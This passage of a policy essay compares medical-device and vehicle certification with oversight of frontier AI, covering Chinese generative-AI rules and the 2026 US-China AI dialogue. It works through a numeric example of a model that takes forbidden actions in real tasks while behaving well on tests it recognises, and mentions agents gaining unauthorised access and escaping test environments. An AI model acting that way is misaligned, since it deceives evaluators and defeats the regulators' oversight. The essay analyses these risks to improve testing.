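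There is also no agreement on what counts as a hazard for advanced AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that one influential proposal counts only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes hazardous only once it has caused that much harm, and who decides. Carmakers can take their safety levels from ISO 26262, while frontier developers write their own, with no industry standard from which to derive requirements.

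The product can also change, because a developer can retrain the model and a customer can alter what it does by giving it new instructions or access to a payment system. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies, so a regulator loses the remedy it relies on most for dangerous cars.

Tests of advanced AI can also mislead because some models may behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that doesn't arise with nodule detectors. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 2% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises nine tests in ten. It will fail only 0.2% of tests, so it has a 55% chance of passing 300 in a row. If it does, the developer would use the 3/n rule to claim a failure rate below 1%, when the rate in real tasks is 2%. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.2% rate.

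Some of this is a difference of degree, since nobody has a complete list of road hazards either, and carmakers also update their networks. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method, though they don't reject safety cases for frontier AI. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. Many proposed safety cases for AI instead base the claim that a model is safe to release on tests at the end of development that found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues think developers could adopt hazard logs, which track each hazard and who must deal with it, and could record the risk that remains after each safeguard. They doubt that many of the quantitative methods will transfer.

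OpenAI's proposal to require documentation during training would meet part of this criticism. It would not settle which hazards belong in the document.

The diplomatic argument also has a weakness. The UN forum for vehicle rules dates from the 1950s, and its members had worked on rules for brakes and lights for decades before they turned to automated driving. Carmakers also lobby for common rules so they can sell one design in many countries. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so they have little commercial reason to want a test that Beijing accepts. Chinese developers have more reason to care about foreign acceptance. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, points out in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that Chinese developers can influence the world market without leading on every capability.

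### One language model in a hospital and in a car

Suppose a company builds a product that uses a general-purpose model to draft reports on chest CT scans. It freezes one version of the model, accepts only adult scans from listed scanners and blocks every other request, so users cannot reach any other capabilities the model has. CMDE can review this product as a medical device because it has a bounded use, a manageable list of hazards and a fixed version.

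The review would still be harder than for a nodule detector. A report can describe the right nodule in the wrong lung, so assessors have to read whole reports. If 400 independent reports contained no serious error, the company could claim a serious-error rate below 0.75%. At 25 statements per report, experts would have checked 10,000 statements to support that figure.

Now suppose the hospital wants the model to act as an agent that orders tests and changes prescriptions. The hazards would then include every action the hospital's computer system lets it take. The company could limit the hazards again by restricting the agent to drafting orders for a doctor to sign, but this works only while doctors read what they sign. Reading 200 drafts at 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes of the day, and a busy doctor will be tempted to skim.

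In a car, the boundary can be firmer. A voice assistant might convert whatever the driver says into one of 12 commands, such as "change lane". The driving system would treat each command like a button press and reject it if the manoeuvre is unsafe. An assessor can test all 12 commands without understanding the language model. However, the assistant could still give bad advice, such as telling a driver using a Level 2 system that it is fine to sleep.

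If the language model plans the car's path itself, it becomes part of the driving system, which assessors judge mainly as a whole. SC34's guidance on large models in vehicles is voluntary.

Sector certification can therefore offer assurance about products that contain a general-purpose model, provided the manufacturer restricts what the model can do. This assurance does not extend to the model on its own. Approval of the CT product is no evidence about whether a stranger could use the same model to plan a cyberattack, or whether an agent built on it would stay inside its test environment.

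### Which Chinese rules reach the model

China has rules that apply to AI models even when they are not built into a product such as a car or a medical scanner. The main ones are the interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies. Companies that offer such services to the public must use lawfully obtained training data. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm. Tools that the public can't use are exempt.

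TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turned these duties into tests. Under its February 2024 document, TC260-003, a provider must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. It must also test the model with at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has covered the same subjects since November 2025.

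These tests examine the model's data and output directly, but they mostly cover content problems such as banned political material, discrimination and infringement of rights. For uses such as medical information and automatic control, TC260-003 also lists inaccurate and unreliable answers as risks and calls for safeguards that suit the setting, but it sets no stricter pass mark for these uses. The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 10%, but nobody would approve a pedestrian detector that failed a similar share of its tests.

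| Use of the model | Approval of the product | How far that approval reaches the model | Generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts CT reports for doctors | NMPA registration | CMDE reviews its data, labels and test results | Probably don't apply if only the hospital uses it |
| Discusses symptoms with the public, without device data | None as a medical device | Not at all | Apply |
| Answers drivers' questions | Vehicle type approval | Hardly at all | Probably apply |
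| Plans the car's path | Vehicle type approval | Mainly through the car's behaviour and the safety file | Probably don't apply |
| Works as a general agent for the public | None | Not at all | Apply |

The last row matters most for frontier AI, and there the Chinese rules focus on what the model writes. TC260 addresses wider dangers in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which is guidance and does not bind developers. The first version, published in September 2024, covers both flaws in models and harm from their use. The second, published a year later, gives more attention to people losing control of AI and to grading risks.

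In mid-2024, MIIT, CAC, the state planning commission and the Standardization Administration issued a guide to building a national AI standards system. The guide was supposed to connect general AI standards with those of individual industries, and it set a target of more than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026. The system's parts included safety and governance, and industry applications such as health care and transport.

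The link to sector regulators is probably closest in vehicles, because MIIT helped issue the guide and the NMPA and CAAC did not. CMDE's 2022 guideline predates the generative AI measures, so it can't give an applicant credit for complying with them. A company whose model reads CT scans for doctors and also answers patients' questions could have to prepare one file on sensitivity and another on forbidden content, and neither reviewer would need to see the other's file. CMDE could use its planned revision to accept TC260's records on training data where they overlap with its own requirements.

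### What the US-China dialogue has covered

The US and Chinese governments now have an official channel for discussing this. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), they agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to start a new round of AI safety talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Later that month, the two countries' leaders agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

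ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage contains a technical requirement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

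The closest thing to technical content is US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no exchange on testing, so it is unclear whether one took place.

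Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* gives a more detailed Chinese agenda. It reproduces an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators. One aim was a shared way of classifying risks, including a definition of serious loss of control. Another was to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report them. The article also calls for more countries to be involved. Similarly, Xinhua reported in September that China's foreign ministry favours a central role for the UN.

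Sector regulators have already answered most of these questions about incidents for their own products. For example, CAAC has a list of reportable events, and there are deadlines for reporting Level 2 crashes. The two governments could draw up a similar list for AI, starting with events both would recognise, such as an agent gaining access to outside computers without permission. Including the model version in reports would also help the other side work out whether it was using the same model.

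Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would start smaller, by sharing limited information about selected incidents, some of it already public. At the same event, which China Daily covered, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, building environments that actually contain a model, and handling models that detect when they are being tested. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now and that standards and guidelines are more realistic.

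*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) argues that the China–US dialogue on AI should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Certification has most to offer on that subject, but some evidence will be harder to share than in the vehicle sector. A good set of questions for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen may itself help someone make one, whereas sharing a track test for stopped lorries wouldn't help anyone cause a crash. The two governments could keep the questions secret and compare methods instead: how many tasks they used, who graded the answers, whether the model could use tools, and how the testers checked that it hadn't recognised the test.
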